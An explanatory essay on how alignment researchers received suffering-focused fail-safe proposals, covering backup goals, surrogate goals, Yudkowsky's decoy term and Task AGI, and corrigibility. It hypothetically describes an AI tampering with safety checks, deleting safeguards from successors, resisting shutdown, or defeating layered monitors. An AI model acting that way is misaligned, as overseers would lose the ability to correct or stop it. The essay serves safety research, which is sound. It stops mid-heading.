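# How the Mainstream Alignment Community Received Worst-Case AI Safety Proposals

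## The fail-safe proposals and the people they were addressed to

Worst-case AI safety is technical research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Most AI safety work aims instead at alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers, or humanity as a whole, want. From 2013 on, a small circle of researchers whose main concern was preventing suffering asked how much suffering would result if people failed to control a very powerful AI, and whether anyone could reduce it beforehand. Alignment work had mostly left this question aside. The researchers presented their answers to a larger community organised around preventing human extinction, whose response is recorded in design essays, comment threads, grant records and written guidelines.

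### Terms

The outcome these researchers most wanted to prevent is called s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might settle tens of millions of galaxies, so the suffering of even a small fraction of that population would outweigh every atrocity in history. In *S-risks* (2017), a talk for newcomers, Max Daniel instead measured the suffering against how much one expects the future to contain anyway. An event can meet the first definition but not the second if it causes far more suffering than Earth has ever seen but is still a small part of a very bad future.

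Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing severe suffering over creating happiness. Some adherents think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others hold that making existing people better off matters more than adding new happy people. Classical utilitarians disagree with both, and consider 10^20 happy lives exactly as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. They therefore see an empty universe as an enormous loss, though it is tolerable on many suffering-focused views. Here, "extinction-focused" describes people and groups whose main aim is to prevent extinction or the loss of a flourishing future.

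A near miss is an AI with almost the right values, whose remaining error produces an outcome worse than extinction. A fail-safe measure reduces the suffering an AI causes if the attempt to control it fails. Researchers borrowed the term from engineering, where it usually suggests a system that fails harmlessly, but they did not promise harmless failure. The measure could count as a success even if the AI killed everyone quickly, provided the alternative was worse.

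### The two sides

Most of the proposals came from the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which opened in July 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page. FRI belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which at first coordinated the German-speaking branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. In March 2020 the staff renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and dropped the EAF brand except for legal purposes. One of the reasons the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave was that academics tended to associate the word "suffering" with charity or activism, so the staff put it in the tagline rather than the name. A second suffering-focused group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, promotes *Avoiding the Worst*, an introduction to s-risks by Tobias Baumann, whose earlier posts explained worst-case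 AI safety most fully.

The proposals were addressed to the mainstream alignment community. Its oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. The community also includes the safety teams at the AI companies and its largest effective-altruist funder, Open Philanthropy, which works closely with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014, but that total covers every cause it supports, not just AI safety.

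The two camps knew each other, and proponents had presented the proposals to the audience they wanted to reach, though the proposals later remained marginal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list includes "Worst-case AI safety / backup goals", a talk Lukas Gloor and David Althaus gave in August 2016 at the effective altruism conference in San Francisco. In April 2017, Daniel spoke about moral threats at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where much of the academic work on extinction risk began.

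### Gloor's 2016 report

The founding text is Gloor (2016), *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a short FRI report from June of that year. It begins with how much has to go right for classical AI safety to succeed. The right group has to build the first dominant AI. That group needs a method for giving an AI values and a satisfactory account of which values to give it. It may also have to get decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) right and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Barring luck, a future mostly free of suffering requires all of this. Gloor argued that avoiding the very worst futures should require less, because any other outcome would suffice, whereas utopia requires a particular one. He credited the central idea to Brian Tomasik, whose essays on astronomical future suffering date back to 2011.

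Gloor sorted the bad outcomes by how much control the builders had.

In the first type, controlled AI gone bad, the builders get the AI they intended, but their intentions are the problem. The AI might protect humans but ignore the pain of animals in its simulations. Its builders might want to punish an outgroup. Or they might give every living person a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, even though some of those people would be sadists.

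The second type is the near miss, in which the builders understand the danger and try to do well. Gloor's example is an AI whose goal describes human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them. Because of a programming mistake or a loophole, the conditions turn out to be bad, and the AI fills the universe with beings who live in them.

The third type, an uncontrolled AI, has goals that nobody intended and that probably do not concern sentient creatures. Suffering arises as a by-product, perhaps because the AI builds worker programs that can feel pain, simulates evolution in enough detail to contain sentient animals, or fights other AIs over resources. Gloor drew the surprising inference that an AI with a more modest goal may cause more suffering. A "paperclip maximiser", the field's stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, gives up paperclips whenever it uses resources for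 a simulation. An AI whose only goal is to protect one existing paperclip does not face this trade-off, so it can use whole galaxies for simulations and defences. The inference depends on such computations being able to suffer, which Gloor treated as possible and did not try to establish.

He had no technical remedy for controlled AI with bad values. Instead, he suggested promoting better values, encouraging cooperation between people with different values, and funding the safety project with the best outlook. He used the term "fail-safe" only for measures against near misses and uncontrolled AI, and he described four such measures.

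- **Differential progress.** Researchers would compare ways of giving an AI values by how badly each could fail, and work on the one least likely to end in a near miss. One open question was whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, lowers s-risk.
- **Safety work where failure would be worst.** Gloor's main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal. A capable learner might seize control of the signal and then have nothing left to do but guard it, which would make it a paperclip protector. He proposed work on interrupting such systems safely, and added that none of this should speed up AI development.
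- **Backup goals.** An AI's goal would have layers. If the top layer failed certain safety checks, a simpler and less ambitious goal would take over.
- **Dummy goals.** During early testing, developers would give an AI a goal that is easy to program, hard enough to reveal progress, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

Gloor thought safety researchers would be most receptive to backup goals, since they already worried about near misses. Dummy goals were meant for projects that took no safety precautions, and he thought the difficulty there would be getting anyone to care. The report already distinguished between the risk that a measure would not work and the risk that its intended users would not bother with it.

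Sotala and Gloor included the backup goal in a journal article the next year, calling it a "fallback goal". They added a warning that this goal should not be to reduce suffering, because in a world with several superintelligent AIs, a rival could then create suffering to extract concessions.

### Baumann's wider programme

Baumann took up the idea in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a September 2017 post that collected possible research topics. He drew on two engineering practices: redundancy, which provides spare components such as backup generators, and fail-safe design, which limits damage through features such as fire suppression. An AI developer could likewise combine many imperfect safeguards. He suggested a separate neural network that would detect plans likely to cause great suffering and shut the system down. He also suggested a tripwire, which would present the AI with a temptation,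 such as an apparent chance to gain power by extortion, and destroy the AI if it gave in. Baumann acknowledged that many of the suggestions, perhaps all of them, might prove infeasible.

In July 2018, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (Baumann, 2018) made the case for the field as a whole. It defined the field by two requirements. Advanced AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its goals, and conflicts among AIs, or between AIs and humans, should not escalate into very bad outcomes. The second requirement covers threats against an AI as well as threats the AI makes.

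Worst-case AI safety differs from fail-safe AI because it also covers cases where alignment succeeds. Even a perfectly aligned AI can face extortion, and its opponent may carry out the threat. Baumann recognized that fail-safe measures could also help with ordinary alignment, though he expected little from them there. If developers block one harmful plan, a capable AI will tend to find the most similar plan that they did not block. Blocking plans is therefore a poor way to get an AI with good values, but it may be enough to prevent s-risks, since the substitute plan only has to avoid vast suffering.

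He argued for the field on the three criteria that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes.

Baumann made few new claims about the importance of worst-case work. Someone who accepts that AI will shape the long-run future still has to choose between alignment and worst-case work, and he thought this choice depended mainly on moral views.

Baumann was cautious about tractability. Preventing particular bad outcomes is plausibly easier than capturing all of human values, because it is a smaller task. But he allowed that the hard part might be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behaviour. If so, the smaller task is not much easier, because a guarantee against suffering is as hard to obtain as any other. Much of the case for fail-safe measures depends on this question, which Baumann left open.

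He was confident that precautions against s-risks were neglected. Few people worked on AI safety, most of them worked on alignment, and he expected this to continue. Companies have commercial reasons to want an AI that does what its users ask, but no comparable reason to pay for precautions against s-risks. If he was right, these precautions would be neglected even if every alignment researcher thought well of the idea, so a shortage of money or staff is not by itself evidence of hostility.

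Baumann also argued that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were the best way to reduce s-risks as well. A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that general methods for controlling AI might serve every goal, just as Google answers wildly different queries with the same algorithms. According to the reply, one could in principle align an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, but in practice people will choose human values or some economic aim. In the same thread, Gloor wrote that he now considered most of his 2016 ideas inapplicable.

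CLR's later claims are milder. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that s-risk reduction might be more solvable than other long-term priorities, "though this is unclear", and that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. It still describes s-risks as very neglected.

### Surrogate goals

The best-known measure in Baumann's wider programme is the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent really values. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gives an example in which Bob can tell Alice, "Give me money or I'll kill you." Alice's original preferences are a function U, which scores outcomes by how good they are for her. To deflect the threat, she adds a term V that gives a terrible score to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, and she now acts on U + V. Bob's best threat becomes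 "Give me money or I'll make the sphere." If negotiations collapse and he carries it out, he makes the sphere and Alice survives.

Alice may still hand over the money, so her new preference does not prevent extortion itself. It also fails if Bob doubts that the preference is real. And the sphere has to be about as attractive a target as her life was. If it is easier to threaten, she invites more extortion, and if it is harder, Bob may go back to the original threat or punish her for the change. Baumann thought the approach was more realistic for AI systems than for people, because designers could build the goal in from the start and a threatener might be able to verify it. CLR researchers later developed a more general version called "safe Pareto improvements".

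### Two predictions

Gloor and Baumann each made a prediction about how others would receive this work.

Gloor made an optimistic prediction. He wrote that people with many different value systems "could get behind" fail-safe work, and that virtually all of them would find the measures positive or at worst unobjectionable. A year later, Sotala and Gloor argued that nearly every moral view gives some weight to preventing vast suffering, but that a classical utilitarian might accept even astronomical suffering in exchange for a still larger amount of happiness. Such a utilitarian would reject only a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all time. Agreement therefore holds as long as a measure doesn't raise extinction risk, and breaks down once it does. They advised looking for measures that reduce either suffering risk or extinction risk without raising the other. Gloor's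 prediction could mean that people would help with fail-safe measures, or only that they wouldn't object to them.

Baumann thought it unlikely that worst-case AI safety would "ever become mainstream". The two predictions are compatible, because many people can approve of a precaution that nobody funds. Baumann's prediction would clearly be wrong if large funders or AI companies took up such work with the stated purpose of preventing s-risks. If they adopted a similar technique for ordinary product safety, he would be half right, because the method would have spread without the concern that motivated it.

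### What the evidence can show

The surviving evidence gives an uneven picture of how people received these proposals. When a MIRI researcher works out on paper why a proposed goal would go wrong, the analysis shows serious engagement, and readers can check it whatever they think of its author. It does not show how many colleagues agreed. Written debates include more people and record where they conceded points, but they omit those who thought an idea was not worth answering.

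Grants and staff numbers are the most direct evidence on the charge of neglect because they can be counted, but the motives behind them are harder to determine. A small total might reflect a low opinion of the work, a lack of applicants, or the missing commercial incentive that Baumann described. Written agreements between the camps record what each side was willing to promise, but not what the signatories privately believed or whether they kept to the terms.

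It is easy to overstate how much one writer's ideas came from another's. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named the idea in a 2017 post, and Yudkowsky arrived at something similar independently. A reader with only the published texts might well have assumed that one writer had borrowed from another. Citations are firmer evidence, though more of awareness than of influence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey of reasons to doubt that anyone can control advanced AI, lists both of Baumann's overviews among its references, but this alone cannot establish that the ideas changed anyone's research.

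Only experiments on trained models can show whether a measure works in the systems tested. Most of the arguments over the fail-safe proposals took place before such models existed, so experiments done now can provide evidence about who was right, but they cannot explain why anyone was persuaded at the time.

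## MIRI's design analysis: keeping an AI far from outcomes worse than death

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, treated the same danger as an engineering problem in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), a short entry for Arbital. Arbital was a reference site where he explained many of his ideas about alignment. He used the term "hyperexistential risk" for any AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that an AI's design should be far from any design that could produce such an outcome. He last edited the entry in December 2017, three months after Baumann published his list of research topics.

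He meant distance in "design space", the set of all AIs that someone could build. Two designs are close if a small change, such as one wrong character in the code, turns one into the other. Most safety principles aim to prevent errors, but this one assumes that an error will get through and concerns which design results.

### One error from the opposite goal

Suppose developers could write down V, a function that scores every possible outcome exactly as human values would, and build an AI to maximise it. Reversing the sign of V would make the same AI seek the lowest-scoring outcome instead. Yudkowsky imagined this happening when a cosmic ray flips a single bit in the computer's memory. The AI would keep its knowledge, its planning ability and its accurate description of human values, but would now use them to pursue −V.

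The danger therefore grows with the quality of the alignment work. A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a later forum thread, pointed out that an AI with a reversed goal would cause the worst outcomes only if its description of what people value were correct. With a poor description, it would probably just use people as fuel and building material.

Extortion raises the same danger even without a bug. If an AI maximises V, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the outcome with the lowest V. Even a rival with no interest in human suffering would then have a reason to prepare the worst possible fate for humanity, and perhaps to carry it out if the AI refused the rival's demands. Yudkowsky saw both cases as examples of a wider problem, in which specifying an outcome to a system in order to forbid it brings the system closer to producing it.

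Yudkowsky did not ask for designs to be as far from extinction as from outcomes worse than death, because he thought nobody could achieve that. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits, so every useful design is close to a lethal one. People accept similar risks in ordinary machines. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, and its makers just try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Yudkowsky thought trying to prevent such errors was plausibly the best anyone could do about extinction.

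Most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills everyone, so outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a computer keeps the last humans alive to torture them, and an AI would have to single out that kind of outcome. Yudkowsky reasoned that designers can stay well clear of a small target, and that the stakes justify reducing even tiny probabilities. He admitted that he was partly hoping the target was small. Gloor's 2016 report had relied on much the same asymmetry.

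### The decoy

One apparent fix is to make the AI rank something harmless as the worst outcome. Yudkowsky considered adding a second term, W, so that the AI maximises U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is for a piece of paper to bear a particular long number, which he derived from the nonsense word "Nopenopenope" so that nobody would write it by chance. If a cosmic ray reversed U, the AI would cover the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to produce the sheets instead of threatening to harm humanity, which is also how surrogate goals are meant to work.

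Some invented scores show what the patch achieves and where it stops working.

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torment | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Marked sheet | 0 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| The AI picks | | | Flourishing | Marked sheet | Torment |

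Without W, an AI that maximised V would pick flourishing, and one with V flipped would pick torment. With W, a working AI still picks flourishing. If an error flips all of U, the marked sheet scores a million and torment only 10,000, so the AI picks the marked sheet. But if the error flips only V, the marked sheet still scores lowest and the AI picks torment, which scores highest.

A forum commenter raised this last case in August 2020, imagining V as the output of a separate program that had learned to score outcomes from human feedback. Someone who had thought of the same problem replied that they expected some clever fix existed, but that developers would also have to protect such critical components against memory corruption. The decoy also creates a new way to fail. If an error flips only W, the marked sheet gets a million points and the AI picks it over flourishing.

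The table treats the four outcomes as alternatives, so it doesn't show how the penalty for W depends on the number of sheets. If a single sheet carried the whole penalty, a reversed AI could write one sheet, collect its million points and use the rest of the universe for torment. A working AI would have an incentive to get rid of people, because they might write the number themselves. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of that would lower its expected score by 100 points, which is the whole difference between flourishing and paperclips. So the penalty has to build up sheet by sheet, with one sheet hardly mattering and only a universe full of paper reaching −1,000,000.

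The August 2020 commenter also passed on a suggestion that needs no decoy, from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Developers score outcomes from 0 to 1 and multiply the score by X, a trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises the product sets X to 1 and aims for the best world, while an AI that minimises it sets X to −1 and aims for the same world.

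Armstrong's scheme works even if an error puts a minus sign in front of the score itself, because the AI can cancel it by choosing the other value of X. But the scheme fails if the error is deeper in the calculation. If the part of the score that counts pain as bad changes sign before the program rescales everything to between 0 and 1, torment may get the top score, and the AI will pursue it whatever the sign of the product. The commenter worried about local errors of this kind.

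### Why the AI would delete the decoy

Yudkowsky himself objected that the AI would not keep the patch. A capable AI may rewrite itself or build a successor, and it would normally pass on its goals because a successor that shares them will help achieve them. W is a rare exception, because nobody would have any reason to produce the marked sheets if W did not single them out. The AI can work this out and prevent the disaster by leaving W out of its successor. In Yudkowsky's terms, the goal is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an AI that has it would choose to change it.

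Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an error will reverse the successor's goal. If the successor has W, the error leads to a universe of paper, and under the scores above the present AI counts this risk as an expected loss of 1 point. If the successor has only V, the error leads to torment, which the present AI scores at −10,000, so the expected loss is 0.01 points. The present AI therefore prefers a successor without the decoy, even though its builders would much rather have a universe of paper than torment.

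Making W smaller doesn't solve this. A reversed AI will choose the paper decoy over torment only if the decoy scores lower, and a working AI would then prefer a risk of torment to an equal risk of paper.

Yudkowsky then sketched a revised patch, in which W could refer to a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. Deleting W would no longer be enough to prevent every such event, so the AI would have some reason to give its successor the same goal. The builders would have to weight W so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing these events and did not neglect V.

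That weighting is hard to get right. The penalty for one event has to be small, or the AI will devote all its resources to preventing it. But the AI keeps W only if it expects to lose more from the natural events than from errors and threats aimed at the decoy, and a small penalty makes that condition less likely to hold. Yudkowsky said only that the second patch might work, then moved on to an answer he considered deeper.

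### A limited AI instead

His preferred answer was to leave out V, or at least the parts of V that describe things people dislike more than death. He had in mind a "Task AGI". An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. A "Sovereign", by contrast, acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals.

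The Task AGI Yudkowsky wanted would avoid all large side effects its operators had not approved, so it would not need a description of torment to avoid causing it. If an error reversed its goal, it might kill everyone. But it would lack the information needed to work out which states people consider worse than death, so the reversed goal would not include any of them. The same would be true if parts of the goal were lost before the reversal.

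Yudkowsky had other reasons to like this design. A Task AGI can ask its users what they mean, and it needs only enough power for the job. Telling it how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but might be simpler than giving it a full account of human values. Arbital's entry suggests that aiming for a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Hyperexistential separation thus gave him another argument for an approach he could recommend on ordinary alignment grounds, so he gave up little by accepting it.

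The entry also warns that a Task AGI will remain a temptation to the people who use it. Separation protects against near misses and extortion, but not against Gloor's "controlled AI gone bad", because an obedient AI will do what a cruel operator asks.

A reader who commented on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* pointed out another drawback. If an AI can't tell death from something worse, it will be indifferent when circumstances force a choice between them. The reader's example was a severely ill person who begs to die and whom the AI would not help. The reader said that how much this matters depends on how often such choices arise. It matters less while human operators are there to make the choice for the AI, but people most need a fail-safe when operators are not there.

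A harder problem is whether a Task AGI that knows so little about people can be useful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured AIs that predict what their users would approve of, debated this with Yudkowsky in the comments on the Task AGI entry. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions safely unless it could predict well what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might be able to make a burrito with few side effects, and report any large ones for checking, without predicting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that a Sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a Task AGI. If Christiano was right, a safe Task AGI would need detailed knowledge of what people most want to avoid, and much of its separation from those outcomes would disappear.

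Yudkowsky later restated the principle in fiction. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a passage from a story that *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* attributes to Yudkowsky. In the story, a civilisation called dath ilan works out in advance how it would build a limited AI in an emergency. One of its rules is to keep the AI far from anything that could minimise its operators' true values. The reasons are again a flipped sign and blackmail, this time by distant superintelligences.

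Other rules on the list support this one. To make the AI hard to blackmail, it should not model other minds in detail. Its scores should run from 0 to 1, and its ordinary work should cover most of that range. A goal containing W would badly break this last rule. If the universe of marked sheets scores 0 and flourishing scores 1, torment scores about 0.99 and paperclips 0.9999, so the AI's ordinary work would cover only the top 0.01% of the range.

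### Value learning and Kokotajlo's agreement

Many alignment researchers have hoped to build an AI that learns what people value, since nobody can write it all down. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a system observes people's behavior and infers their goals. Yudkowsky concluded that an early AI should not try to infer human values in general. If an instruction such as "learn all human values" is enough to identify V, it is also enough to identify the worst point of V.

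He made a possible exception for an AI that learns from human-labelled examples. The labellers could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad", so that the AI never learned to tell these outcomes apart. He thought this would move the design substantially further from a hyperexistential catastrophe, but warned that some unlucky error might still lead the AI to V.

Another reader on Arbital doubted that anyone could learn values without learning disvalues in equal measure, because finding out whether someone values a cheeseburger requires comparing having it with not having it, and finding out whether they value being free of pain requires comparing that with being in pain. Giving the worst fates a shared label answers part of this objection. An AI could then learn that pain is worse than comfort without learning how to rank the worst fates, and a reversed AI or an extortionist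 would need that ranking.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, linked to Yudkowsky's entry in October 2021 and wrote that he basically agreed with it. He was replying on the EA Forum to *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (MichaelStJules, 2021). MichaelStJules then asked whether the argument meant that value learning research was risky, because it made an AI more likely to represent the worst outcomes and optimise for them. Kokotajlo answered "Yep!" and added that the situation was complicated and involved many factors.

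Two short comments are weak evidence of a community's views. Kokotajlo had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk before he joined OpenAI, so his view is a poor guide to how the extinction-focused side saw the matter.

The fullest reply to MichaelStJules came from an AI safety researcher posting as steve2152, who granted that an AI fully aligned with human values would carry two sources of s-risk that other AIs might lack: sign errors and threats from other AIs. But steve2152 thought sign errors were less of a problem than they sounded, and was unsure whether anyone was still working towards full alignment. Christiano and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had both said that narrower, task-limited alignment was a better aim, and the last steve2152 knew, MIRI seemed to be pursuing it too. In an update, steve2152 called this an overstatement. To the extent that researchers weren't pursuing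 full alignment, they could accept Yudkowsky's conclusion without giving up any of their work.

### Agreement without a reply

Yudkowsky's entry shows that he agreed with Gloor and Baumann that some AI outcomes are worse than extinction and that designers should take special care to avoid them. But he cited no suffering-focused work in it, and it is not a documented reply to either of them. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk treats his decoy as an independent idea. He also did not write as a spokesman for MIRI, so the entry doesn't show what his colleagues thought.

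The agreement extends to method. When Yudkowsky preferred a Task AGI to an AI that learns all human values, he was comparing designs by how badly each could fail, as Gloor had urged. He argued the point in more technical detail than Gloor's short report did. This entry suggests that the suffering-focused researchers did not need to persuade MIRI's founder that the problem was real.

### Models trained on human text

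Yudkowsky wrote the entry before large language models became the basis of the leading AI systems. These models first learn by predicting large amounts of human writing, including histories of torture, moral philosophy and stories like Ellison's, so they can describe fates worse than death before developers train them for any particular job. If separation requires an AI to lack the information needed to identify such fates, as Yudkowsky wrote of the Task AGI, then these models lack that separation from the start. They also break dath ilan's rule against modelling other minds, since predicting what people write involves a good deal of such modelling.

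The principle remains clear if it applies only to what the AI aims for. Yudkowsky's warning about shared labels partly supports this reading, because he worried that an error might identify V "in a goal-valent way", meaning in a form that could serve as a goal. After the first stage of training, developers usually train a language model further on human ratings of its answers, and they decide what the ratings distinguish. If only one kind of answer gets the lowest mark, a sign error will aim the model at it, as happened when a bug at OpenAI reversed the reward for a version of GPT-2. No answer stands out as the worst if raters give all terrible answers the same low mark.

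This version of the principle offers much less protection. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI that maximises its makers' true values has everything it would need to minimise them except the desire. A language model that already has a concept of torment may be in a similar position, with only its training keeping it from acting on a malicious instruction. steve2152 expected developers to give AIs a prominent, human-like concept of suffering whether or not anyone concerned about safety asked for it, in which case keeping the concept out was never realistic.

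The risk from a sign error also depends on how the AI acquires its goal. In the thread about bugs, one participant expected that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would most likely fail to learn at all. The participant found a catastrophic sign error more conceivable in an AI that already knew a great deal about the world and then received a formal goal that it interpreted literally, but seriously doubted that developers would build AI this way. Language models fall between the two cases. They acquire most of their knowledge first, as in the second case, but later training changes their behaviour gradually, which gives developers a chance to notice a problem.

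One line of work at MIRI would fit the narrower reading. Max Harms, a researcher there since 2017, studies AIs that let people correct and modify them and have almost no other goals, as 80,000 Hours explained in its introduction to an interview with him. Such an AI could know all about torment without having a goal that ranked good and bad futures for humanity. If its goal were reversed, it would resist its operators, which could be deadly, but it would have no particular reason to seek torment. Harms argues for the design for other reasons, mainly that any richer set of values would become distorted as the AI improved itself. Most AI developers try to give their models good values, which puts a rough version of V back into the AI's goals.

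## Whether backup goals and dummy goals could work, and what their authors later said

A backup goal is a simpler goal that takes over if an AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. An AI that would delete Yudkowsky's decoy from its successor might also delete a backup goal. Gloor gave backup goals one paragraph in his 2016 report and named two difficulties. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances. Caspar Oesterheld, whom Gloor thanked for contributing ideas to the report, also wrote a paper on backup utility functions that year.

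### Which checks would trigger the backup

Mechanical faults are relatively easy to handle. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the stored goal, the system can compare the damaged copy with an intact backup and switch to that. The comparison requires no understanding of ethics, but it can't detect a mistake that the programmers made in the original goal, because both copies contain it.

Near misses mostly come from mistakes of that kind. In Gloor's example, the conditions specified as good for people are actually bad. The builders might check that plenty of people exist and live in those conditions, but a universe of miserable creatures would pass that check. Catching the error would require a better account of what is good for people than the main goal contains, and builders who had one would already have put it in the main goal.

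They could check for suffering instead, which is a smaller task. In his list of focus areas, published on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Baumann wrote that safeguards would need a way to detect suffering, and that a technical definition would make this easier. He noted that Cambridge researchers had recently designed an AI system to assess pain in sheep. Judging whether a worker program inside a computer can suffer is much harder, and such programs are among the main victims in Gloor's scenarios. Baumann also suggested looking for signs that tend to accompany suffering. For example, the AI might need a person's permission before it created any sentient being. This would make detection simpler, though the detector would still have to recognise a sentient being.

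Even with a perfect detector, the AI's builders would have to decide how much suffering should trigger the switch to the backup goal. Suppose the AI's main goal is leading to a future with a thousand happy lives for every miserable one. A classical utilitarian would want the AI to keep pursuing it, while many people with suffering-focused views would want the backup to take over. Gloor expected virtually every value system to find fail-safe measures at least unobjectionable, but any threshold the builders chose would favour one side.

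Switching to a backup goal also doesn't fix faults that lie outside the goal. Gloor's near misses include an AI that cares about the right beings in the right way but has bad prior beliefs, a mistaken picture of what the world consists of, or a flawed decision theory.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same concern about alignment techniques in general. Safety researchers increasingly rely on several layers of protection because no single technique is certain to work, but the layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Five safeguards that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing will all fail about 3 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if whatever defeats one defeats the rest. Baumann hoped that at least one of many flaky measures would work, but an AI clever enough to get around one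 safeguard may well be clever enough to get around the others, so the true figure is probably much closer to 50 per cent.

### Why an AI would stop the backup from taking over

Even if the checks are good, the AI may still interfere with them. Suppose its main goal assigns 100 points to the future it is working towards and 10 to the future the backup goal would bring about. Until the switch happens, the AI judges both futures by its main goal, so it will sacrifice up to 90 points to keep the checks from triggering the switch.

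MIRI had been working on a version of this problem before Gloor wrote. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) introduced the notion of corrigibility because rational agents have default incentives to resist anyone who tries to shut them down or change their preferences. They analysed goals that might make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. A backup goal works in much the same way, except that an automatic check triggers it and the AI then pursues a new goal instead of shutting down.

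One possible repair is to let the AI score the future by whichever goal is in force at the end. But if the backup is easier to satisfy, the AI has a reason to trigger the checks itself. The designers can remove that reason by adjusting the scores so that the AI expects the same number of points whether or not the checks fire. If it expects 100 points under the main goal and 10 under the backup, they add 90 to the backup. The AI then gains nothing by tampering with the checks or by maintaining them, so it will let the monitoring equipment fall apart if this saves a hundredth of a point.

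Baumann saw the incentive to remove safeguards as the central problem. He thought developers should avoid creating that incentive rather than just bet that the AI couldn't get around its constraints. He had no rigorous solution, but suggested building the safeguard into the goal itself, for example as a "never cause suffering" component strong enough to override everything else.

How strong that component has to be depends on the AI's other goals. If those goals can earn it unlimited points, a penalty of a million points for causing vast suffering won't deter it from a plan that causes such suffering but earns more than a million. Baumann therefore wrote that the penalty would have to be infinite. But then even a one-in-10^30 chance of vast suffering would carry an infinite expected penalty, so the AI would use all its resources to reduce that chance and never get to its other work.

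He thought the approach more promising if the other goals had an upper limit. If they were capped at 1,000 points and suffering carried a penalty of a million, no gain could justify guaranteed suffering, though the AI would still accept a risk of just under one in a thousand to gain all 1,000 points. He also suggested a "moral parliament", in which several value systems vote on what the AI does and the anti-suffering faction has a large share of the votes, perhaps a majority.

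Later theorists have taken up similar ideas for ordinary safety reasons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that under standard expected utility theory, an agent has to bypass a shutdown instruction if doing so scores higher. "Non-Archimedean" utilities are scores under which no amount of one good can make up for losing another, which is roughly what Baumann's infinitely strong term would require.

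*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more detailed version. It ranks an assistant's goals so that a lower goal matters only when the higher ones are tied. The top goal gives the assistant +1 for waiting for a human to respond to a proposed action, −1 for acting straight away and −1 for switching itself off. Another safety goal can reward it for keeping the off switch working, and the ordinary task ranks fifth. The paper proves that, for a single step, an assistant that follows this ranking optimally will wait and preserve the switch, even where one that simply maximised reward would not.

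The ranking avoids the paralysis caused by an infinite penalty on future suffering because its top goal concerns what the assistant does next. The assistant can satisfy that goal completely by waiting, and then turn to the others. The infinite penalty causes paralysis because the assistant can never reduce the chance of future suffering to zero.

This is progress on the incentive problem, since it shows that an agent with the right goals would leave the switch alone. But a fail-safe has to work when the builders have failed to give the AI the goals they intended. If training distorted the main goal, it may have distorted the ranking as well. Only builders who have largely succeeded in controlling an AI can rely on it to have a backup goal, so backup goals suit the safety-minded builders whom Gloor expected to be most receptive.

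### Whether blocking a plan is enough

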